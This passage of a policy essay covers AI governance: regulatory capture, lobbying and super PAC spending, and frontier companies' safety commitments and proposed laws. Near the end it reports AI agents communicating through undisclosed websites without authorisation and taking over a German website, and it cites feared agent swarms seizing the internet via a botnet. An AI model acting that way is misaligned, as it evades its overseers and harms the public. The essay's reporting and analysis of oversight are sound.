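Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that scientists can't govern a new technology by policing themselves, that oversight has to include people outside the research community, and that someone has to review the rules regularly. The nuclear record supports them on self-policing, since Szilard's publication ban and his appeal to Truman both failed. But Aidinoff and Kaiser go too far when they say that scientists have never been good at anticipating the social and political effects of their inventions. Franck and his colleagues foresaw the arms race, and roughly when it would start, better than the people who overruled them. They did not foresee how the government would use secrecy against scientists like themselves.

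The one real similarity Martin and Halina find between AI and the bomb is that technical specialists' views on how to use a technology "often hold little sway" with the people in charge. The campaign against the May-Johnson bill is a partial exception. It suggests that researchers have more influence when they speak publicly, before a legislature has decided, and on a question that voters also care about. But this is only one case, and Congress was writing a law from scratch.

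The route of Szilard's petition, which Groves held up, offers the most practical lesson. In companies as much as in governments, a warning needs a way to reach the person who decides without passing through the people it criticises. OpenAI's leaders missed the significance of their own team's early signs of trouble in 2026, even though anyone who, like Groves, could have held them up may not have done so.

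Aidinoff and Kaiser take their working example of oversight from biology rather than physics. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to propose safety rules for recombinant DNA, a technique for combining genes from different organisms. The proposals became the basis of federal guidelines the next year. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on the evening the guidelines came out, and the city then set up a review board of scientists, doctors, officials and other residents. The board met in public twice a week that autumn, and Harvard and MIT scientists explained their experiments to it. In February 1977 the city adopted stricter rules than the federal ones, and it still became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

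The scientists spoke, the residents' representatives decided, and the universities accepted the result. But the city could threaten to ban the experiments within its limits, and a ban would have protected its residents from most of the danger. Few governments have that power over AI. A city that banned training AI models would still be exposed to models trained elsewhere.

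## Commercial interest and the charge of regulatory capture

The Harvard and MIT scientists who explained recombinant DNA to Cambridge's review board worked for the universities that wanted to run the experiments. The board could still use their advice because it knew what they wanted and the city could refuse to allow the experiments. Critics of AI companies think legislators today are in a weaker position, since the companies have far more money at stake and can influence officials in ways the public rarely sees.

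### How capture works

In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory, an established company asks for strict rules because it can afford them and a new competitor can't. Suppose a licence costs $10 million a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.02 per cent of its revenue on the licence, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half. The large company might gain more from losing a competitor than it paid for the licence.

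*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition, in which capture occurs when industry influence produces a policy that goes against the public interest. Getting a rule weakened can therefore count as capture too, but lobbying for a law that benefits the public does not, even if the company that lobbied for it profits.

Companies can start influencing regulation long before anyone drafts a rule. They may hold a workshop for officials on which AI risks matter most, or publish their own safety practices, which legislators then use as a starting point. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue about technical details, because they have the best figures and other groups struggle to keep up.

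AI companies know more than officials about their own models, and can publicise the good results and keep quiet about the rest. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because it changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and legislators who realise how little they know turn to those companies for help. The case for consulting researchers starts from the same gap in knowledge, so it supports consulting several kinds of researcher.

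Staff who move between government and industry take their contacts with them. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act that would have covered the company. Companies have also paid for technical staff in Congress. This gives legislators expertise they badly need, but one former staffer thought the arrangement made the strictest rules less likely.

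Research funding influences policy more slowly. Companies pay for university laboratories and lend them computing power, and some of the academics they support later advise officials.

### What policy experts told Wei and colleagues

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from Congress, universities, think tanks and a foundation. Four were with Europeans. None of the experts worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI in the United States.

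| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing information | 9 |
| Status, or officials' respect for technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

These counts show which channels the experts noticed but don't measure how well each one works. The sample was small and not random. It also predates most of the political spending described below, so donations would probably rank higher today.

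Most of the interviewees didn't think industry had captured American AI policy, and they worried more about weak rules than about strict ones that shut out competitors. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One said AI companies weren't trying to do this because they hadn't yet turned their products into successful businesses. That reason no longer holds, since Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Another said that legal barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars, which still seems right for the most capable models.

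*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but finds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. Its greater concern is that groups such as lawyers and doctors would use a regulator to protect themselves from AI.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of capture in 100 articles published around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. They found 249 cases that fitted one of their 27 patterns. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common. The study is good evidence of what the industry argues, but weaker evidence of capture, because a company that says a rule would slow innovation may be correct.

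### Federal lobbying

Companies must report what they spend on lobbying the US federal government. Anthropic's 2025 figure in the table is the sum of its four official filings, as listed on Legilist. The other figures are 2025 totals from Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, as reported in Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* and in Raw Story.

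| Company | 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet, which owns Google | $16.6 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | About $3 million |
| Nvidia | Almost $5 million | $1.25 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | Just under $3 million | $1.2 million |

*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta spent more on lobbying in 2025 than any other company in any industry. It gives a lower figure for Alphabet, $13.1 million, perhaps because Alphabet files through several subsidiaries. Not all of this money went toward lobbying on AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025.

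The AI developers spend less on lobbying than the older technology companies, but their spending is growing much faster. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Anthropic had spent only $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025. Nvidia's figures aren't strictly comparable with the other two companies' because it uses a different legal definition of lobbying.

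Anthropic's lobbying covered export controls, children's safety online and who should pay for data centres' electricity. OpenAI's covered security tests for its most advanced models and protection from antitrust law when competitors share information. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a filing doesn't show whether the lobbying worked, or even whether a company supported each part of a bill.

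Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Anthropic has supported stricter rules than OpenAI wants, and it outspent OpenAI in each of the first three quarters of 2026. But Meta alone spent about three times as much as Anthropic in the second quarter.

### The super PACs and the 2026 midterms

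A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Two networks of these committees fought over AI in the November 2026 midterms.

| | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A single, light set of national rules | Stricter oversight |
| Main named backers | Greg Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic |
| Money raised | $125 million in 2025, by its own count | $80 million by September 2026 |
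| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The Leading the Future network began in August 2025. In its official filing, its main committee reported raising $50.3 million directly, much less than the network's own total, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Andreessen and Horowitz run a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI. OpenAI says it is independent of the network, though OpenAI's head of global policy reportedly helped conceive the network, according to *'I got crushed'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

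Public First Action is a non-profit with its own super PACs. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February, saying it didn't "want to sit on the sidelines" (Birnbaum, *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*). By September, half of the group's $80 million had come from Anthropic (Scripps News, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*). But Transformer reported in *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* that Anthropic had barred the group from using its $20 million to influence federal elections. Some of the money for campaigning therefore came from other donors, many of whom the group hasn't named, which is awkward for an organisation that wants AI companies to face more scrutiny.

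The election results are from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. About 85 per cent of Leading the Future's candidates won, against 59 per cent of Public First's, but many of Leading the Future's were in safe seats. The two groups came closest to a direct contest in June, when Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law, lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him, and Public First spent $15 million to support him. In South Carolina, committees linked to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who also lost. Public First's winning candidates included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who sponsored the AI laws of California and Colorado.

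Both networks mostly stayed out of close races in November. An analysis by The Intercept, summarised by HR NEWS, found that they spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general elections. Advertising probably has more effect in a primary because there are fewer voters and most of them know little about the candidates.

Leading the Future also chose to advertise on subjects such as the economy and immigration instead of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Voters who saw these advertisements wouldn't learn which AI policy the donors wanted, so a victory for one of the super PAC's candidates is weak evidence of public support for that policy.

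Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, thinks the Leading the Future network wanted to frighten legislators away from AI safety altogether, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. If she is right, winning seats may not be the main purpose, and the $8 million spent against Bores could influence legislators who never faced a hostile advertisement. But Byron Donalds supported state AI rules that the network's donors oppose, even after it spent over $2 million to help him become governor of Florida.

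### The accusations against each side

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups. Sacks was responding to a post in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described his fears about AI. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

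Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most capable models. Sacks then objected that a regulator for AI would make models wait for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage to China. Kahn, who sides with Amodei, notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though all of them have to follow food safety rules. Regulation can leave plenty of competition, though a restaurant is much easier to open than a frontier AI company.

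Sacks has interests too, because venture capitalists invest in the start-ups he says he is protecting. Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some companies that accuse others of capture. A post on the forum LessWrong describes a tactic called *reverse regulatory capture*, in which an industry warns that large companies will control the regulator, and people who distrust large companies end up opposing regulation.

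Gabriela Ramos, a former senior official at UNESCO, made nearly the opposite complaint in Arab News. She welcomed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but thought his proposals might be an attempt to prevent government regulation. She also objected that the standards body planned by Demis Hassabis, who had recently stepped down as head of Google DeepMind, would give companies too much influence over how it was run and funded. In her view, companies that profit from a product shouldn't be the only ones to judge its risks or decide how much risk society should accept. She asked who would choose the outside evaluators Amodei wanted inside companies, and whether antitrust law would allow competitors to agree on a slower pace.

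Sacks thinks that Anthropic wants too much government regulation, while Ramos suspects that it wants to avoid regulation. Both could be right about different proposals, but hardly about the same one. Amodei's November 2026 outline of a federal law answers part of Ramos's complaint but does nothing to satisfy Sacks.

Companies that oppose regulation face a simpler accusation, that they are spending money to prevent it. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center told Scripps News that Leading the Future's spending was "absolutely going to pay off once the new Congress takes office". According to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute thinks the industry lobbies both to deter regulation and to win government support.

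### How to tell sincere advocacy from strategy

A company could send Congress the same letter supporting a rule whether it believes in the rule or expects to profit from it. To tell which, we need a rule that only a sincere company would support.

A rule can be costly to a company but also benefit it by holding back its competitors. If the benefit is larger than the cost, a purely strategic company would support the rule, and a sincere one probably would too, so observers cannot infer a company's motives from its support. Support is much better evidence of sincerity when the cost is larger than the benefit.

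For example, suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or strategic, and the company then supports a rule that would cost it money. If a sincere company would do this half the time and a strategic one a tenth of the time, the observer should put the chance that the company is sincere at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 per cent. If both kinds would support the rule equally often, the chance stays at 50 per cent.

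A strategic company might still support a costly rule to improve its reputation or to prevent something worse, which makes Ramos's suspicion hard to refute. If a company expects a strict law, supporting a mild one saves it money, so *c* should be measured against the law that would otherwise pass.

Other evidence of a company's sincerity includes whether it tells legislators the same thing in private as in public, accepts enforcement by people it doesn't choose, and keeps supporting a rule once that rule starts to cost it money. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that publicly support regulation are much less supportive in private.

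The test applies to opponents of regulation as well. When a company opposes a rule that would cost it money, its opposition could be sincere or strategic. If it opposes regulation because it thinks government should leave the market alone, we would expect it to turn down government help too. Kak's account suggests that much of the industry wants that help.

### Anthropic's support for California's SB 53

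According to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, Anthropic was the only major AI developer to endorse SB 53, the 2025 California bill that became the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law requires large AI companies to report on safety.

This is hard to reconcile with Sacks's version of the charge. The reporting duties apply to large companies, including Anthropic, so they are unlikely to burden start-ups with paperwork. If the law had protected large developers from new competitors, OpenAI, Google and Meta would have had the same reason to endorse it, and none of them did. The article adds that a sophisticated strategy probably wouldn't have antagonized the federal government.

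But the endorsement fails the strictest version of the test. Anthropic had published its own safety policy in 2023, so a law requiring such disclosures was probably easier for it to comply with than for a large competitor that disclosed little. The former staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described this motive, saying that large companies may want to turn what they already do into law so that their competitors have to do it too.

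Anthropic's support for SB 53 is therefore decent evidence that it wasn't trying to shut out small companies, but weak evidence about whether it wanted an advantage over large ones. Its support for tighter export controls on chips is even less informative about its motives, because those controls mainly burden Nvidia and Chinese developers. Anthropic would support them just as readily for strategic reasons as for sincere ones.

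Californian legislators didn't have to work out Anthropic's motives before they voted. If the law serves the public, it isn't capture on Wei and colleagues' definition, whatever Anthropic wanted, and Anthropic's sincerity wouldn't improve a law that failed to serve the public. A company's motives matter most when legislators have to rely on its word, for instance about what an unreleased model can do.

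### Employees who own shares

An employee with shares gains when her company does, so she has some of the same interests as its executives but much less influence. Anthropic set up a political committee in April 2026 that relies on voluntary contributions from employees, and the law limits each employee to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). It would take 5,000 employees giving the maximum to match the $25 million that Brockman and his wife gave Leading the Future.

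An employee who owns shares in her company could gain or lose money from a policy she supports. If her company stopped training models while its competitors continued, her shares would probably lose value. The effect of a slowdown at every company is harder to judge, because it might reduce future profits but could also keep the leading companies ahead. Most signers of the July 2026 letter worked for one of those companies, so their shares aren't clear evidence for or against their sincerity.

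OpenAI's staff are a better example. After the Bores race, employees objected strongly to Brockman's plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million, and he dropped the donation. If lighter regulation would have raised the value of their shares, they were arguing against their own financial interest. But some may have been worried about the company's reputation, which also affects its value.

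Employees can also contribute to capture without meaning to. Experts in seven of the interviews mentioned status, the respect officials give to people with technical skill or social standing. One said that companies promote "the builders" as the only people who understand AI well enough to know that nobody should fear it. An engineer who sincerely believes this is still useful to her employer. Without accusing anyone of lying, a legislator can guard against this influence by also asking engineers from other companies and researchers outside the industry.

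### Academics who take industry money

Influence over academics came up in 10 of the 17 interviews. Researchers who study large models often depend on companies for computing power, and one think-tank leader said this steers them towards work that is useful to whoever owns the computers. An AI ethics researcher remembered asking a small group at a conference, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share of them had.

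A company can benefit without changing anyone's mind by finding academics who already agree with it and paying for their laboratories, their teaching cover or their seats on advisory boards. Suppose that ten academics study a proposed rule, and five support it while five oppose it. If a company's money lets the five opponents publish twice as much as the others, a legislator who reads everything will find two papers against the rule for every one in favour, even if all ten academics are honest.

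The charge of capture therefore applies better to the pattern of funding than to most individual academics. A professor who recommends a rule that would hurt the company funding her gives roughly the same evidence of sincerity as a company that supports a law that would cost it money. A professor who agrees with her funder may be just as sincere, but readers have less reason to rely on her word alone.

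Disclosure helps readers judge a single paper, but it doesn't reveal which papers went unwritten for lack of money. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding and better access to computing power and data for academics. These measures would cost governments far more than a disclosure rule, but they would support researchers whom companies have no reason to fund.

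## How the AI companies' positions compare

By December 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had endorsed pacing frontier AI, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg saw no need for the whole industry to slow down. The companies also differ over who should set limits and how much they will do before a law forces them to. The table compares them on five points, along with Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. The rows for Safe Superintelligence and xAI rely mostly on what Sutskever and Elon Musk have said, because neither company says much about policy.

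| Company | Catastrophic risk | Who should decide | Binding rules backed or opposed | What it has bound itself to do | How freely its researchers speak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Serious, but careful developers can make it very small | Public authorities able to block a model | Backed California's SB 53; wants compulsory tests and waiting periods | Embedded evaluators; a trial 14-day wait | Senior staff publicly supported Coxon after he resigned |
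| **OpenAI** | AI far beyond human understanding may be beyond human control | "Society", by means it hasn't specified | Opposed SB 1047 in 2024; has wanted mandatory national rules since September 2026 | Embedded evaluators | Dropped its non-disparagement terms in 2024, but some former staff still fear retaliation |
| **Google DeepMind** | Hassabis thinks the next steps are critical for humanity | A public-private standards body, in Hassabis's proposal | Did not endorse SB 53 | A safety framework of its own | Staff have discussed extinction risk in interviews |
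| **Meta** | Zuckerberg expects new safety problems | Mostly each company for itself | Did not endorse SB 53 | A framework for holding back its riskiest models | Its chief AI scientist signed the July letter; the company declined to comment |
| **xAI** | Musk has warned of it for years | Musk accepts some regulation | Musk supported SB 1047 | A risk framework of its own | Little public evidence |
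| **Safe Superintelligence** | Treats safety as a central technical problem | Sutskever signed the letter asking for government help with pacing | No prominent position | A stated aim of keeping safety ahead of capabilities | Little public evidence |

In the summer of 2025, five of the six companies had to decide whether to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for complying with its AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused because it thought the code went beyond the act. We can learn less about their differences from the White House accord of September 2026, since all five signed it and nobody can enforce it in court.

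### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, the company names abilities that would make a model much more dangerous, such as substantially helping someone to build a biological weapon, and specifies in advance what safeguards a model with each ability needs. It then tests new models for these abilities. Anthropic originally promised to pause if a model developed one of them before the safeguards were ready.

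Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor reported the change under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The new version relies more on published plans for safety work, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on regular Risk Reports.

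Anthropic's old rule required a pause whenever safeguards were missing. The new one requires a pause only if Anthropic is also well ahead, so the promise is weakest when rivals are close behind. The argument for this change makes sense if Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. But any developer can say this about itself, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

Anthropic's Amodei wrote in November that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would discover that it was wrong.

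### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Less than seven months after Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause, Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

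He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act as agents or to deceive anyone in a significant way. Studying their alignment then, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The benefit depends on companies spending the time on safety, and outsiders can't check that without access to the companies. His plan therefore starts with access:

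1. Each frontier developer gives a team of embedded evaluators, from an organisation such as METR, continuing access like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
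3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei didn't want to rely on legislation alone for the second step. He wrote that companies should also set standards voluntarily because laws take time, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

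Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But bank supervisors have the state's authority, whereas a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can limit what they see. By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. According to thezvi, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was giving them an employee's full access, partly because both companies have intellectual property to protect. That reason is understandable, but it lets the companies decide which secrets evaluators may see, and the secrets they withhold could include evidence of a safety problem.

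### Anthropic's turn to binding rules

Anthropic came to support considerably stricter regulation during 2026. In January, Amodei still thought transparency legislation was the right place to start, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By June, he wanted to go beyond transparency to "more serious and binding regulation", Quartz (2026) reported. In its framework that month, the company proposed fines tied to a developer's global revenue.

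Under the rest of the June framework, as The Decoder describes it, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. Whistleblowers would get legal protection, and the government could block risky models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the proposals would revive the charge of regulatory capture.

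Amodei's five principles of November 30 go further. He published them when a new law had become more likely. Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Companies would have to assess risks before training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as before releasing it. A government agency or a licensed outside body would test models, and the authorities could stop their training as well as their release. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. A company that obeyed every rule would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

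These proposals give governments far more power than the transparency laws Anthropic supported earlier. But thezvi thinks a reluctant company could probably comply on paper with any law on risk reports. He points out that Anthropic itself wrote a compliance document for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

One of the principles would require companies to wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, which regulators could extend. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) points out that Anthropic's own trial lasts only 14 days. Suppose a company normally uses each new model for 120 days of research before the next one is ready. If all that research had to wait, a 14-day delay would lengthen the cycle by about 12 per cent, and a 60- to 90-day delay by 50 to 75 per cent. The real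 effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models in the meantime.

The shorter trial shows that Anthropic will do much less alone than it wants a law to require of everyone. That doesn't show that Amodei is insincere, because a company that waited 90 days alone would lose ground to rivals. The trial still gives human researchers two weeks to study a new model before it contributes to the next one, and Anthropic can use the model for safety and security research during that time.

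Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic says it will extend the delay to its next model beyond January if its safeguards still aren't good enough. Smaller research projects have continued.

### OpenAI's return to regulation

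In May 2023, Altman proposed licensing powerful models, one of the strictest forms of regulation. OpenAI then moved far from that position. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, which would have required assessments of catastrophic risk and the ability to shut models down (Jolyen, 2026, *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*). In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield developers from state laws. Two months later, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous.

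OpenAI had also changed who ran its politics, making Chris Lehane its vice-president of global policy in 2024. Lehane had worked in the Clinton White House and later helped the cryptocurrency industry defeat its opponents in elections. Lapowsky reports in *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight* that some staff were stunned when they read about his methods. The former employee who described this reaction asked for anonymity for fear of retaliation, as did many of the others Lapowsky interviewed. Their fear suggests that some people still don't feel safe to speak, even though the non-disparagement terms have ended.

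OpenAI began to ask for more federal oversight in June 2026, when it published a blueprint for governing frontier AI. The blueprint would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the blueprint's most important obligations, such as comparable transparency reports, depended on earlier steps that OpenAI hadn't spelled out.

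On September 9 Lehane asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation". Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, reports that he wanted developers to follow common testing rules, undergo independent assessment and report incidents. They would also monitor models for misalignment, give prompt written notice when a model got around security controls, and pass an alignment evaluation before deployment. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* adds that the framework would apply only to the few companies building the most powerful models and would not cover open models.

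OpenAI also backed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to endorse. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, the company said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities. That may well be true, but OpenAI was also under pressure. Reuters had just reported that its agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unauthorised communication. Company officials had known for weeks that agents had taken over a German website and kept quiet about it.

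Lehane's requests soon became more specific. On September 15 he supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for outside audits. Meanwhile, the company's president was helping to fund a super PAC that wanted to override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*). OpenAI's position in late 2026 is therefore much closer to Anthropic's than it was a year earlier, but not all of its leaders have supported that position with their money.

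### OpenAI's proposed limit on superintelligence

In their essay of November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers could raise these limits as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that the two wrote they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes Altman admitting that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about".

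They suggest using perplexity, together with other tests, to decide when a model has reached a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. For a text of *N* pieces, where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next, it is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

Lower scores mean better prediction. A perfect predictor would score 1, and a model that always gave the right piece a probability of one in ten would score 10.

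A regulator would find this hard to use alone. The score depends on which text the company uses and how its model divides that text into pieces. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published for its models, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A model could therefore become much more capable without reaching the limit, and nobody outside the company could easily tell.

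The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. Amodei's outline, published a few hours earlier, says the authorities could stop a model's training. OpenAI's outline says society must decide how far AI should surpass people, but not which institution would represent society.

The two companies also seem to disagree about self-improving AI, but less than their statements suggest. Amodei wrote in September that it was starting to happen across the industry, while OpenAI said it "is not happening today". OpenAI meant fully autonomous self-improvement, which it said nobody should pursue until it was safe. OpenAI still wants to build an automated AI researcher, which *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists as one of the company's main goals, while finding ways to keep people involved. Both companies are trying to automate AI research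 while warning about where it could lead.

### Hassabis and Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis and his team have been working on a public-private standards body for AI safety. Ramos, a critic of the plan, expects the new organisation in Amodei's second step to be similar. Such a body could draw on companies' knowledge while including officials. But its standards would bind a reluctant developer only if a law or a contract required compliance.

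On August 5, 2026, Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. He told staff he believed that artificial general intelligence was close and that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). He also said he would spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

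Ramos writes that Hassabis left to focus on broader questions about advanced AI and its governance. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with his thinking, who said that nobody had forced him out and that he found little satisfaction in being a technology executive. Nothing in these accounts suggests that he left in protest over safety.

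The change matters for Hassabis's proposal whatever his reasons were. He may have more time for standards, but he no longer runs the division that would have to follow them. Koray Kavukcuoglu now oversees the Gemini models and reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. One Google executive told Albergotti that people at the company expected the change to accelerate AI development. Hassabis's support for a standards body doesn't commit Google to obeying one.

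Google DeepMind has had a Frontier Safety Framework since 2024. Like Anthropic's policy, it defines levels of dangerous capability and the precautions required at each level. DeepMind's researchers seem fairly free to speak, since Neel Nanda, Mary Phuong and Danny Sawyer have all discussed AI risk or the July letter in public.

### Zuckerberg's case against a general slowdown

In February 2025, Meta published a framework under which it would not release a model it judged high-risk, or continue developing one it judged critical-risk, until it had reduced the danger. That July, Zuckerberg wrote in a note on "personal superintelligence" that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly.

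Zuckerberg didn't join the calls for pacing in September 2026. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He seems to argue that a company can hold back its own model when it finds a problem, without an agreement that makes every company wait.

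Meta's delay is decent evidence that this can happen, but weaker evidence that every company will do the same, especially when a company is losing to a rival or hasn't noticed the problem. According to InfoCom, Amodei thinks one company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. If he is right, Zuckerberg would need to show that all frontier developers can be relied on, and Meta's good decision can't show that.

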